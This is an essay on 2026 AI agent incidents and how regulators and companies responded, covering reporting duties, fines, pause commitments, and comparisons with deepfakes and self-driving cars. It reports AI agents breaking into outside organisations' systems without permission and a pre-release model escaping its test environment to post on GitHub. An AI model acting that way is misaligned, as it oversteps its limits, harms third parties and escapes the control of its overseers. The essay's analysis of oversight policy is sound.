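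It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be to require a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not filed one for the "RubyGems" security incident, although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

A trigger based on behaviour would avoid much of this argument. A law could require a report within 72 hours whenever an agent acts on an outside organisation's systems without that organisation's permission or its own operator's instructions, even if it was in a test or did no harm. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's three break-ins, the attacks in the UK institute's test, the false police tip and the wiki. It would also cover trivial cases, such as the assistant that changed bookings at a gym, so a regulator might accept a monthly count of those.

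### What governments and companies did in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, US authorities mostly asked for information. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Mission Local reports that members of Congress also demanded key records, with little success.

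The outside investigation was also limited, because its researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but could not assess the people who were supposed to stop them. A regulator choosing between an audit and a suspension would need that assessment most.

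The EU had stronger powers, but only from August. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described the incidents as the first test of enforcement (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cited the Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and added that lawyers disputed how far the act reached. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

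The White House chose voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed on 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until 31 December to do so, while minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are meant to apply are settled. The accord also has no penalties, so it is unclear what would happen if an audit found problems.

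Developers imposed the quickest limits. In October, when Anthropic disclosed Claude's unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was well aimed because it removed the condition that had let tests reach outsiders, but it came more than two months after the company had found the first three break-ins.

KQED reports that OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that another model, Astra, had crossed a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until security controls improved. That response had a trigger and a condition for ending, as a good plan should, but OpenAI chose both and judged whether they were met. The pauses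 applied to particular models and some of the work on them, so they aren't evidence of a general halt to training.

Promises to pause may also be getting weaker. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they approached certain limits.

At companies that use AI, incidents often reach senior leaders without leading to a change in governance policy. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an IBM survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. In the survey, 80% said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of that group had changed their AI governance policy as a result. Nearly half of all respondents therefore reported an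 incident but no policy change. Some may have fixed the problem in other ways, such as by changing software or retraining staff. The question covered more than agents, and IBM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI consulting.

National governments have few established systems to use when a threshold is crossed. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

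### Deepfakes and self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues' two case studies suggest that a response works only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The paper attributes the lasting rise in adjusted deepfake risk from March 2022 to the release of easy-to-use face-swapping tools such as Roop. But it also lists Roop as the cause of the 2023 surge, so the cause of the earlier rise is uncertain.

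The researchers then compared average risk in the three months before and after government and company measures. After TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, adjusted risk fell by a statistically significant 1.78 standard deviations. They found no significant change after the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. They think this is because a platform can remove videos, while a broad framework can't reach thousands of anonymous users with copies of the software.

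The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When TikTok introduced its policy, 19 months before the lasting shift, recorded incidents were close to zero, so it can't show that a platform could reverse the problem later. A wave of labelling by platforms in March 2024 had no significant effect. By the same method, risk also rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a contest to *detect* deepfakes. If that rise was a coincidence, the fall after TikTok's policy could be one too. Three months was too short to test the AI Act, because most of its duties didn't yet apply.

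When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its autonomous driving, federal investigators opened an inquiry and several states tightened their rules. Regulators knew which company was responsible, and it needed permits to operate. Reported incidents returned to their usual level within a year, partly because fewer cars were on the road, but reducing exposure is the purpose of a suspension.

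### Which case agents resemble

Agents currently resemble both. Many run on models that a few developers host on their own computers. Those developers can monitor them, restrict a tool or withdraw a model, as Uber could park its cars. Other agents run on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and change, and nobody can recall those copies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since many such models are already free to download and many come from outside the US.

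How much a regulator can achieve through developers depends on how many agents run on hosted models and how many on downloaded open-weight models. Suppose a new safeguard on hosted models prevents 80% of their incidents. If hosted models account for 90% of all agent incidents, the total falls by 72%. If they account for half, it falls by only 40%, and by less if some users switch to downloaded models to avoid the safeguard. The share of agent activity on open-weight models is therefore worth tracking as a separate indicator.

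Abraham and colleagues suggest that regulators could also intervene through cloud computing companies, providers of access to models, and hosting platforms. Another option is the owner of the system an agent acts on, since such systems usually have one. For example, a payment agent running on a downloaded model still needs an account, and the bank can cap its payments or block it. A bank can't do this when an agent sends cryptocurrency from its own wallet, which is another reason to monitor the growth of tools that let agents do so.

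### Do reporting duties punish candour?

Reporting an incident may put a company at a disadvantage to competitors that keep quiet. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it faced an investigation and demands for its records. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment, though models may also have escaped at other companies. Meta disclosed incidents soon afterwards.

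The usual reply is that this supports imposing a duty, because a duty would also apply to the companies that stay silent. OpenAI seems to have come to a similar view. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants a stronger SB 53, though stricter rules may also suit a large company better than its smaller rivals.

But a duty works only if companies expect to be better off reporting. Suppose a report leads to an investigation that costs the developer $5 million. If the developer hides the incident and it comes out, it pays for the investigation and a $1 million fine, the most that New York can impose for a first violation. Reporting is cheaper only if

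chance that it comes out > 5 / (5 + 1) = 83%

If the fine rose to $3 million, New York's maximum for later violations, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above 63%. A *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for those who report promptly, would lower that figure much further. If it cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, the figure would be 8%.

Abraham and colleagues propose this kind of protection for companies that disclose near misses. Current laws offer less. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which limits embarrassment. But under New York's act, the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue, and the act does not relieve developers of any other legal duty. The objection therefore has some force against current laws.

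Keeping reports confidential prevents other companies from learning from them. California will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York will follow a year later. A regulator could instead circulate the technical details within days, without the company's name, so that others can check for the same fault.

A broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm regulators with minor cases. Setting shorter deadlines for more severe incidents would help, and Abraham and colleagues suggest 24 hours for the most severe and 15 days for the mildest.

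### The cost of early limits

The other main objection is that limits imposed before the danger is clear sacrifice real benefits to prevent harm that may never come. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while acting late may leave society exposed. The same argument arose in California in 2024, when eight of the state's members of Congress called the risks behind an earlier bill, SB 1047, "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

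Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, says the summer of 2026 proved the bill's critics wrong. That summer's events showed that agents can escape and attack outsiders, which is part of what the critics doubted, but not that SB 1047 would have prevented this. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI's tests continued after the warnings in May and June, or might have reviewed the paperwork and found nothing. Two members of Congress who opposed the bill told Mission Local they had no regrets, and one argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

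The objection is strongest against suspension and weakest against reporting, which stops nobody from using an agent. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma because it produces the evidence that later rules will need. Limits can also be narrow. For example, if a person must approve only the riskiest 10% of payments, the agent still handles the rest alone.

Acting late can also reduce adoption. Uber and Cruise each suspended their self-driving operations after a single serious accident. Similarly, a company whose payment agent empties an account may ban all agents, including those that worked well.

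How long it is safe to wait before responding depends on whether anyone could still act later. A developer can restrict a hosted model after the first serious incident, so it can start safely with light limits and watch the indicators. It can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to apply any test or threshold meant to prevent harm from that model before the release.
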